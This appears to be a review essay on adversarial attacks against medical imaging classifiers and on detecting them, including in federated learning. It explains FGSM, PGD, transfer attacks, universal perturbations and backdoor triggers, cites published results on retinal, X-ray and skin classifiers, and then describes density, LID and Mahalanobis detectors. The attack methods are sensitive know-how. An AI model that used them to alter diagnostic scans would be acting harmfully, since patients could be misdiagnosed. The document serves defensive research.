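# Detecting adversarial inputs to medical imaging models without centralising patient data

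## Diagnostic classifiers, adversarial images and federated learning

An adversarial input to a medical imaging model is a scan that someone has slightly altered to make the model give a wrong diagnosis. The alteration can be too faint for a clinician to notice. Researchers try either to detect such scans before anyone acts on the diagnosis, or to build models that diagnose them correctly anyway. Both approaches need many images, but hospitals are often unable or unwilling to put their patients' images into one shared archive. With federated learning, hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its own images.

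In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) consider money the most likely motive for an attack. A clinic that earns a fee for each treatment could alter healthy scans so that a model classifies them as diseased, or a company could manipulate the results of a drug trial. In both scenarios the attacker already works inside the healthcare system. An outsider would need to breach it, but that may not be difficult. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone on over 2,000 unprotected servers.

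### From pixels to a diagnosis

Optical coherence tomography (OCT) measures how tissue reflects near-infrared light and produces greyscale cross-sections of the retina. In 2018, Kermany and colleagues built a classifier that sorts these scans into four classes: choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina, which calls for urgent referral), diabetic macular oedema (swelling from leaked fluid), drusen (deposits that are often an early sign of macular degeneration) and normal. They trained it on 108,312 images from 4,686 patients, and it matched human experts on 1,000 test images, according to Shaw in *AI Transfer Learning and Retinal Disease*. *Deep Learning Technology Applied to Medical Image Tissue Classification* reports that the classes were very unequal in size, with 51,140 normal images in the training set and only 8,617 with drusen.

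The classifier receives a scan as a grid of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It is a neural network, which applies a long series of simple arithmetic operations to the grid. Training sets the constants, called weights, used in this arithmetic. The early layers slide small filters, often three pixels by three, across the grid. Each filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights and adds up the results, so one filter might give a high value at a bright horizontal edge and another at a dark pocket of fluid. Later layers apply further filters to these outputs and shrink the grid. The result is a feature vector, a list of perhaps one or two thousand numbers that summarises the whole image.

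A final layer turns the feature vector into four scores, one for each diagnosis. The softmax function then converts the scores z into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Suppose the scores are 3 for neovascularisation, 1 for oedema, 0.5 for drusen and 0 for normal. The probabilities are then about 0.79, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, so the classifier outputs neovascularisation.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that answer is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis. It is about 0.24 if the patient has neovascularisation and about 3.2 if the retina is normal.

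The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each showing how much the loss rises or falls for a tiny change in one of the numbers it depends on. During training, the computer repeatedly calculates a slope for every weight and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, working through the whole training set. The same calculation also gives a slope for every pixel, so an attacker can keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss, pushing the model towards a wrong diagnosis.

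### What counts as an adversarial image

Write x for the original scan, y for the true diagnosis and f for the classifier. An altered scan x' is an adversarial image if it meets three conditions:

- no pixel of x' differs from the same pixel of x by more than ε;
- the true diagnosis is still y;
- f(x') ≠ y.

The number ε is the perturbation budget. On a scan with 256 levels of grey, a budget of 1/255, or about 0.004, lets the attacker change every pixel by one level. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a more general version that allows other distance measures. They add that many but not all papers also require the classifier to have classified the original correctly.

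The second condition is the weak point because the mathematics does not verify it. Carlini and colleagues assume that sufficiently small changes do not alter the true class. This assumption needs some care for medical images because the regions that decide a diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels, as Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*. The assumption is hard to doubt when the perturbation is limited to one grey level, but with a much larger limit an attacker could in principle erase a small, faint lesion, making "normal" a fair reading of the altered image.

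The attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that maximises the loss L(f(x + δ), y). Some attackers accept any error, while others want a specific one. Changing neovascularisation to "normal" delays an urgent referral, and the reverse leads to a bill. The budget only crudely represents what real attackers can do. Carlini and colleagues call this way of limiting the attacker "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum standard. A classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

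An attack of this sort takes place after training and is called an evasion attack in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data or the model itself. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the attacker plants a trigger in some training images, such as a small bright square in one corner, and later adds it to any scan that the model is to misread. The attacker therefore needs access to both the training data and the scans that the finished model reads. Privacy attacks try to find out, for example, whether a certain person's scan was in the training set, and do not change the diagnosis. A detector built to find tiny changes in pixels does not protect against a corrupted training set, and it may miss a backdoor trigger,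 which need not be tiny.

### Scanner faults, unfamiliar machines and painted tumours

Suppose a failing component adds noise to a scan, and the classifier labels a diseased retina as normal. This is not an attack, because nobody intended it, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such faults out of their taxonomy. But the three conditions above do not require intent, so the faulty scan satisfies all of them if the noise stays within ε and the diagnosis changes. Work on adversarial images therefore has some value for ordinary reliability, which Carlini and colleagues count among the reasons for doing it. Random testing is poor at finding very rare failures. If a classifier errs on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the error, whereas an attacker who searches for it may well find it. This benefit is limited to faults that change the image by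 no more than ε. A fault that blanks out a strip of the retina changes those pixels by far more and may leave nothing to diagnose, so the sensible response is to scan the patient again.

Scans from an unfamiliar machine can cause errors without being adversarial. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, trained a system on OCT scans from one manufacturer's machines. It made the wrong referral decision for 5.5% of 997 patients scanned on those machines, a rate comparable to that of the two best retina specialists in the study. For 116 patients scanned on another manufacturer's machine, the error rate was 46.6%. These scans were genuine, and none was an altered version of a scan the system had read correctly, so they do not meet the definition of an adversarial input. The researchers then added 152 scans from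 the new machine to the training data and retrained the first stage of the system, which maps the tissues in the scan. The error rate on the new machine's scans fell to 3.4%.

An adversarial-input detector trained on untouched scans from one machine may flag every scan from another. De Fauw and colleagues ran five copies of their tissue-mapping network, and the five maps differed strongly on scans from a new machine. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but it does not show whether the cause is a new scanner or an attacker.

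In the last case, someone deliberately paints a convincing tumour into a healthy scan, a change far larger than ε. Bortsova and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of manipulation because it alters what the picture shows, whereas an adversarial image keeps the content and changes only the model's answer. A classifier that reports the tumour is wrong about the patient's condition but right about what the image shows, and a radiologist might well agree with it. Whether the classifier has made an error therefore depends on which of the two "true diagnosis" means. Under either meaning, making the classifier resistant to small perturbations does not help, because the change is not small. Checking that the file is the one the scanner produced would help, and so might a detector that looks for traces of editing. Bortsova and colleagues judged this kind of tampering less likely than adversarial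 noise because realistic synthetic lesions were hard to make and control. That judgement now looks dated, since image generators have improved a great deal since 2020.

### Detecting an attack and classifying correctly despite it

A detector answers a yes-or-no question about the scan, and Dong and colleagues describe it accordingly as a second classifier, with the label 1 for attacked images and 0 for untouched ones. Robust classification skips that question and aims for the right diagnosis whether or not anyone has touched the image. Its target is a low value of

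E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ],

where the maximum runs over all changes δ within the budget and E is the average over patients. In words, the classifier should do well on the worst version of each scan that the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can usually compute that worst version exactly, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and report the robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still gets right.

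Even a perfect detector supplies no diagnosis, so someone has to repeat each flagged scan or read it by eye. In practice, detectors also flag some genuine scans. With a false positive rate of 5%, a clinic that reads 1,000 untouched scans a day would set aside 50 of them. A robust classifier doesn't set scans aside, but it doesn't flag attacks either, so the hospital may never learn that somebody is tampering with its files. It also tends to be less accurate on ordinary images. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that detecting adversarial inputs is as difficult as building a defence.

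Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model and its defences. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the weights, so they train a substitute model, compute an adversarial image on it and use that image against the target. Bortsova and colleagues consider attacks without full access to the target the most realistic for medical systems. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to defeat.

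These categories overlap. If an attacker has every weight of the diagnostic classifier but does not know that a detector runs beside it, the attack is white-box but not adaptive. Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box, which is reasonable if "white-box" means knowledge of the whole system, including the detector. Keeping the terms separate is safer when judging detectors. Carlini and colleagues regard success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum. Following an old rule of cryptography, they assume that the design of a defence will become known.

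### Training together without pooling images

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised federated averaging at Google with mobile phones in mind. In the medical version each client is usually a hospital, and a central server coordinates them. One round runs as follows:

1. The server sends the current weights of the model to the hospitals.
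2. Each hospital k trains the model further on its own n_k images and arrives at new weights w_k.
3. Each hospital sends w_k back to the server. The images stay where they are.
4. The server computes w = Σ (n_k/n) w_k, where n is the total number of images, and the next round starts from w.

Suppose hospital A has 9,000 retinal scans and hospital B has 1,000. One weight in the network is 0.50 at the start of the round. Training at A moves it to 0.60, and training at B moves it to 0.20. The server sets it to 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.56, and does the same for every other weight.

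If each hospital takes a single gradient step on all of its data, averaging the resulting weights gives the same model as one step on the combined data. Hospitals normally take many steps before they report back, to reduce the number of rounds. This equality then no longer holds, and it becomes important that the hospitals start from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits. When the two networks began from different random weights, their average was a bad model. When they began from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging resembles the second case because every round begins from shared weights.

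Differences between hospitals cause more problems for the method. In the example, hospital B's patients count for a tenth of the average, even if only B sees many cases of drusen. Yoo, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning*, list the ways medical data can be non-IID, meaning distributed differently from client to client. Some diseases are common in one region and rare in another, hospitals buy scanners from different makers, and one hospital may see five times as many patients as its neighbour.

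Hospitals accept these complications partly because a single site often has too few images, especially of rare diseases. Another reason is legal, and Yoo and colleagues trace the rise of federated learning to stricter rules on personal data, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Removing names and dates of birth from scans is not enough to protect privacy, because a patient's face can be reconstructed from a CT or MRI scan, as Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) note in *The future of digital health with federated learning*. Hospitals also have reasons to keep ownership of their scans. A well-curated collection is expensive to assemble and has commercial value, and a hospital that keeps its images can later withdraw them from a project, which is next to impossible once copies have been shared. Federated learning does not fully protect privacy, because the weights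 that hospitals exchange can leak information about patients. Clinical use also lags well behind research. Only 13% of the studies in *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*, a systematic review from January 2026, reported use in a real clinic.

Keeping the images apart also makes manipulated scans harder to investigate. Rieke and colleagues observe that the developers of a federated model cannot look at all of its training data, or examine an individual case to see why the model got it wrong. An engineer who suspects tampering may therefore never see the scan, whereas with a pooled archive they could open it and compare it with thousands of others.

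## How small changes to a scan alter the diagnosis

Changing one pixel by one grey level has almost no effect on a diagnosis. But a 224 × 224 scan has 50,176 pixels, and an attacker who knows the slope of the loss with respect to each one can choose small changes whose effects add up.

### A worked example

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which has no inner layers and simply adds up weighted pixels. Suppose it has to tell diseased retinas from healthy ones. It computes the score

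s = Σ w_i x_i + b,

where x_i is the value of pixel i, w_i is the weight for that pixel and b is a constant. The probability of disease is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is what softmax reduces to with two classes. Take a diseased retina with a score of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. The weights are a mixture of positive and negative numbers, and their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.01.

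The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.004, about one grey level. They darken every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004 and brighten every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.004 × |w_i|, or 0.00004 on average. Over the whole scan, this adds up to

0.004 × 0.01 × 50,176 ≈ 2.0.

The score falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and the probability of disease from 0.82 to about 0.38, so the classifier now classifies the retina as healthy. The shift would be somewhat smaller on a real scan, because a black pixel cannot get darker.

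Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each pixel is equally likely to go up or down by 0.004, most of the changes cancel out. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is 0.004 × 0.01 × √50,176 ≈ 0.009, assuming weights of similar size. The shift from the deliberate change is 224 times this standard deviation. The ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it grows with image size.

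### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why adversarial images exist, and derived an attack from it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(f(x), y)).

Here ∇_x L is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each pixel, and "sign" replaces each slope with +1 or −1. Each pixel therefore moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. For the linear classifier above, the formula gives the changes in the example, and no other attack with the same budget does better. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the formula on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits legible, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

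FGSM calculates the gradient only once, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this not to matter much. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests that assumption on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined at bends. The original image and its FGSM version lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. The worked example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it is only a rough guide to a real diagnostic network, because the gradient measured at the original scan may change before the step is finished.

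### Smaller steps and random starts

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, dealt with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one. Their basic iterative method starts from x_0 = x and repeats

x_{t+1} = clip( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(f(x_t), y)) ),

where α is the step size. The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. With a budget of 0.004, a pixel that began at 0.500 may end up anywhere from 0.496 to 0.504. If a step takes it to 0.505, clipping brings it back to 0.504.

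Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterative method on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes. The iterative method was more effective at budgets below 48 grey levels. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so a large budget ruins the picture for people as well, whereas the iterative method makes finer changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, then moves any image that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With a limit on each pixel, this projection is the same as clipping. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that starts from a randomly chosen point within the budget. The attacker can run it many times and keep the result that is worst for the model.

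Random starts also help to show how good the attack is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at altered images that were far apart but had very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The results support this conjecture but don't prove it, and the researchers accept that a few points with much higher loss could exist where gradient methods rarely reach.

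How robust a model appears can depend on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for small photographs to withstand attacks. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that testing with FGSM underestimates a model's worst-case vulnerability. PGD has become the standard attack for testing defences, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

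### The first attacks on medical classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues applied PGD to classifiers for diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays and melanoma in magnified photographs of skin. All three classifiers used ResNet-50, a common network design, and were trained first on ImageNet (pre-training) and then on medical images (fine-tuning). This practice is routine in medical imaging because labelled scans are scarce.

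Finlayson and colleagues ran the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack for 20 steps, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, or five grey levels. For the transfer attack, they computed the changes on a separately trained network of the same design. They also tried a clearly visible patch that covered part of the image and was not subject to the pixel limit.

| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
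|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, transfer | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, transfer | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Guessing between two possible answers would be right about half the time. An accuracy of zero means the attack reversed every correct answer, and the classifiers' average confidence in their wrong answers was 100%. The patch is too visible to count as an adversarial image in the sense used here, but it is more practical because the same patch works on any picture. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix one to a camera lens, which would corrupt the image before there was a file to protect.

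Later work needed much smaller changes. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked ResNet-50 classifiers for the same three diagnoses, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, or one grey level. White-box PGD cut accuracy to 0% on retinas and X-rays and to 0.4% on skin images. FGSM was nearly as effective on the first two but left accuracy at 30% on skin images. On X-rays, PGD pushed accuracy below 1% even at 0.3/255. An ordinary file with 256 grey levels would round away a change that small, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software had opened the file.

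Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, found the same weakness in cancer imaging. With a perturbation budget of 0.004, PGD lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on chest CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. The remaining accuracy almost equals the original error rates of 24.6%, 23.6% and 7.6%, so it probably doesn't reflect partial resistance to the attack. The most likely explanation is that the attack reversed nearly every answer, which made the originally wrong ones right.

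### Are scans easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues argue that medical classifiers are more vulnerable to attack than classifiers for everyday photographs, although they also found the attacks easy to detect. In the worked example, the shift in the score was the budget multiplied by the sum of the slopes, so a classifier is fragile if many pixels have a noticeable slope or if the slopes are steep. Ma and colleagues give one reason why more pixels would have a noticeable slope in medical classifiers, and another why the slopes would be steeper.

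One possible reason small changes to a scan can alter the diagnosis is the scan's texture. One study mapped the gradients across several images and found that some scans had much larger high-gradient areas than the photographs did. Rich biological texture may make the model's output sensitive to regions unrelated to the disease. The researchers consider this only part of the explanation, because photographs can have complex textures too.

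Ma and colleagues think small changes to a scan can alter the diagnosis mainly because the networks are too complex for the task. ResNet-50 was built to sort photographs into a thousand classes, and its inner layers produced much simpler patterns for scans than for photographs. The researchers also plotted the loss while shifting an image by up to 8/255 in two adversarial directions. The loss rose very sharply around scans but stayed fairly flat around photographs, and they attribute the sharp rise to the same excess complexity.

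Ma and colleagues observed the sharp loss surfaces but inferred the role of network size. Instead of testing it directly, by training networks of several sizes on the same scans and attacking each one, they cite Mądry and colleagues, whose own experiments give some evidence against the claim. On handwritten digits and small photographs, larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, even with ordinary training, and attacks transferred to them less well. Scans could behave differently, so these results do not refute the explanation, but it has little support.

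The comparison with photographs also mixes two kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues compare their budget of under 1/255 for scans with one of more than 8/255 for photographs, which they take from earlier work on targeted attacks. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, possibly out of a thousand, whereas any error counted as success in their own attacks on scans. When Kurakin and colleagues accepted any error, FGSM halved accuracy on photographs at 2/255, the smallest budget they tried. The real gap may therefore be well below eightfold. Medical classifiers are very fragile when the attacker has the weights, but nobody has shown in a matched experiment that they are more fragile than other classifiers.

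### When an attack carries over to another model

Bortsova and colleagues studied transfer attacks by someone who can neither see the target model's weights nor submit trial scans to it. In that setting, the changes to the scans became visible before the attacks became highly effective, and the researchers concluded that medical systems "may not be very easy to attack".

The study used 88,702 retinal photographs, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 microscope images of lymph node tissue, with two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. It measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the model ranks every pair the wrong way round. The main experiments used ε = 0.02 on pixel values scaled from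 −1 to 1, the largest setting tested that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, which is half as wide, this is a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels.

A control experiment shuffled the values of each adversarial perturbation at random among the pixels. At this budget, the shuffled noise lowered the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.85 and had no measurable effect on the other two datasets, while the unshuffled FGSM perturbation lowered the retinal AUC to 0.44. Real networks therefore show the same contrast between random and coordinated changes as the linear example. PGD did less damage than FGSM here, with an AUC of 0.56, so the stronger white-box attack is not always the stronger transfer attack. This may be because PGD fits its changes more closely to the substitute model.

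The next table gives the AUC under attack, averaged over FGSM and PGD and over the two designs. "From scratch" means training began from random weights instead of weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

| Target and substitute | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pre-trained | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both pre-trained, same design, same data | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
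| Both pre-trained, different design, same data | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both from scratch, same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both from scratch, same design, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both from scratch, different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Both from scratch, different design, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Shared pre-training made the retinal attack highly effective, even between networks of different designs. Bortsova and colleagues think that networks with a common origin keep some of the same features and so separate healthy from diseased images in similar ways. The attacker's substitute network has to match the target's pre-training, however. When a substitute trained from scratch attacked a pre-trained retinal classifier of the same design, the classifier's AUC stayed at 0.80. On lymph node images, by contrast, pre-training did not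 improve accuracy, and it made attacks between networks of the same design less effective.

Training the substitute on different patients usually weakened the attack, even though both sets of images came from the same collection. Images from two real hospitals would probably differ more, because both the scanners and the patients would be different. By comparison, the transfer attack by Finlayson and colleagues had nearly every advantage except access to the target's weights. Their substitute shared the target's design, pre-training and, according to Bortsova and colleagues, training data.

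Keeping training data private gave much less protection to a small pre-trained model. Bortsova and colleagues trained retinal classifiers on only 3,906 images and attacked them using substitute models trained on 39,028 images from other patients. When the classifier and substitute had the same pre-training and design, the attack reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When both were trained from scratch, the attack barely changed the AUC, but it was only 0.61 before the attack. They recommend that developers consider avoiding pre-training and standard designs if performance does not fall too much. For a hospital with a few thousand scans, doing so might remove most of the model's usefulness.

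Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, tested transfer on a broader range of networks. They used seven networks, seven attacks, five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 and four sets of images (tissue slides, skin, retinas and chest X-rays). The attack success rate, which they defined as the share of altered images that the target misclassified, was 72–82% between convolutional networks and 91–93% between vision transformers, a newer kind of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another.

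These figures are weak evidence about diagnostic models, because Curl and colleagues used the ImageNet weights without fine-tuning them on medical images. A network with no training on scans will get many untouched ones wrong, and under this definition those errors count as successful attacks. Raising the limit on the size of the change sixteenfold increased transfer success between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success is largely independent of the size of the change, but the lack of fine-tuning seems a likelier explanation. Whether fine-tuned medical transformers are more exposed to transfer attacks remains open.

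### What the attacker must have

The attacks described so far used medical images, either the scan under attack or a collection for training a substitute model. Joel and colleagues say later work overturned the common assumption that attackers always need such a collection and that hospitals could therefore protect a model by keeping its training data secret.

A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any scan, without a new calculation for each patient. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) showed that such patterns could defeat classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic retinopathy and pneumonia. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) describes how the same researchers then made patterns without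 any medical images. They fed 100,000 everyday photographs to a medical classifier one at a time, calculated a fast gradient sign method (FGSM) step for each, and added the steps into one pattern while limiting its overall size.

Minagi and colleagues added the patterns to medical images and counted how often the diagnosis changed. For their main network, Inception-v3, it changed for about 80% of skin images, 50% of chest X-rays and 40–60% of OCT scans. The patterns were almost imperceptible, and random patterns of the same size changed far fewer diagnoses. The X-ray figure understates the danger because half of the test patients had pneumonia and the pattern made the classifier call most images normal. It therefore missed most of the pneumonia cases, while its answers for healthy patients stayed correct. Patterns made from medical images changed even more diagnoses.

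The method works because fine-tuning leaves a network fairly similar to the one first trained on photographs, so it responds to photographs and scans in similar ways. Training from scratch made the patterns less effective but did not stop them from working. However, Minagi and colleagues computed the patterns on the target model itself, so their attacker needs its weights. Keeping the training data secret helps little once an attacker has the weights. Bortsova and colleagues found that if the weights stay private, secret data can still make a transfer attack harder, though much less so for a pre-trained model.

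An attacker who has the model's weights needs little else to craft an adversarial scan. PGD with 20 steps takes 20 gradient calculations per scan, and an attacker who doesn't know the true diagnosis can usually use the model's prediction instead. An attacker without the weights has to train a substitute model, which is easier if the hospital used a popular design, ImageNet pre-training and a public dataset. Both attackers normally also have to alter the image between the scanner and the classifier. Photographs of skin may be an exception. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial photographs of everyday objects and rephotographed them with a phone, and a large share still fooled the classifier.

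A hospital that trains a model alone can try to keep the weights on its own servers. In federated learning, a central server sends the current weights to every participating hospital in each round, so a dishonest participant already has the access it needs for a white-box attack.

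## Detecting manipulated scans from a model's features and responses

An attack that changes every pixel by one grey level doesn't visibly alter the scan, but it must still change the model's diagnosis. The final layer computes the diagnosis from the feature vector alone, so the attack usually has to move that vector far from its original value. Most detectors look for this shift by comparing an incoming scan's feature vector with those of scans known to be genuine. They turn the comparison into a score and flag the scan if the score crosses a threshold.

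Studies often report a detector's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random attacked scan as more suspicious than a random untouched one. The AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how well the detector works at the single threshold a hospital has to choose.

### Density around the scan

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that genuine images of one class occupy a small part of the space of possible feature vectors. An adversarial image leaves the region of its true class and moves towards the region of the wrong one, usually without getting all the way in. The detector therefore measures how crowded the space is around the new image, counting only training images of the class that the classifier has just predicted:

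K(x) = (1/n) Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ² )

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of the new scan, the x_i are the n training scans of the predicted class, and the double bars mean distance. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training scan's contribution falls with distance. With σ = 2, a training scan at distance 1 contributes exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 and one at distance 4 contributes exp(−4) ≈ 0.02. A scan labelled "normal" that has few normal training scans near it gets a low total, and the detector flags it.

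The exponent must be negative. Otherwise, the most distant training scans would contribute the most, and the density would rise as the scan moved away from the training data. The formula in the medical study by Ma and colleagues lacks the minus sign, presumably because of a misprint.

If σ is too small, the density has gaps between training scans, and genuine scans fall into them. If σ is too large, the density is so smooth that attacked scans are hard to distinguish from genuine ones. More training data allows a smaller σ, so the method should work worst for rare diseases, which have few scans to train on.

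Feinman and colleagues followed several handwritten digits through the steps of an iterative attack. The density for the true class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the point where the prediction changed. The method can therefore miss an image pushed far enough into the wrong class, because such an image has many neighbours there and no longer looks unusual.

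### How quickly the neighbourhood fills up

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, gave an example in which density cannot distinguish an adversarial point from a genuine one. Each point had 50 neighbours, the same mean distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). The points differed in how fast the number of neighbours grew with distance.

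That growth rate is a measure of dimension. Doubling the radius of a circle on a flat sheet multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In general, the dimension is

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁),

which gives ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the sheet and ln 8 / ln 2 = 3 for the ball. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) replaces the volume with the share of data points within a given distance. The detector estimates it from the distances r₁ to r_k between the scan's feature vector and its k nearest neighbours:

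LID(x) = − [ (1/k) Σ ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

If a scan has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives about 1.7. If the distances are 3.0, 3.4, 3.7 and 4.0, it gives about 7.6. In the second case, no neighbour is close and all four are at almost the same distance, which is typical of high-dimensional space.

Attacked images should have higher values because an attacker can alter every pixel separately, whereas genuine images vary in a limited number of ways. An attacked image ends up just outside the surface on which genuine images lie, and its neighbours tend to come from more than one class. In the example above, the estimate was 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the genuine one.

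The full detector computes an LID value at every layer of the network and combines these values using logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. To save time, it can search for neighbours in a random batch of training images, and a batch of 100 with 20 neighbours was enough to separate the two groups. Ma, Li and colleagues trained the classifier on genuine, attacked and randomly noisy images, labelling the noisy ones harmless so that the detector would not flag ordinary noise.

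Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the measure ineffective against adversarial images computed on a different network from the target. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, so the result may not carry over to scans. It is still worrying for hospitals, because an attacker may well lack the target's weights and have to use another network.

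### Distance from the average scan

The third kind of detector summarises each class by an average and a spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built theirs as follows:

1. Compute the average feature vector μ_c of the training images in each class c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix S for all classes together. It records how much each feature varies around its class average and which features vary together.
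3. For a new image, compute the distance to every class average, scaled by S, and keep the smallest.

The resulting score, based on what statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance, is

M(x) = max_c [ −(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c) ].

The Mahalanobis score is zero for an image at a class average and becomes more negative as the image gets further from that average. Suppose one feature normally varies by about 1 unit and another by about 10, and the two are unrelated. A deviation of 5 units in the first feature adds 25 to the squared distance, but the same deviation in the second adds only 0.25. Ordinary distance would treat the two deviations as equal.

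Lee and colleagues made two additions. They computed the score at several layers and combined the results using weights learned from validation images. Before scoring each image, they also shifted it slightly in the direction that raised its score, a defensive use of the fast gradient sign method. On small photographs, with a threshold that let 95% of genuine images through, the detector caught 95.8% of images made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to find a small change that fools the model, compared with 82.9% for LID. Researchers still use both methods as points of comparison, for example in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

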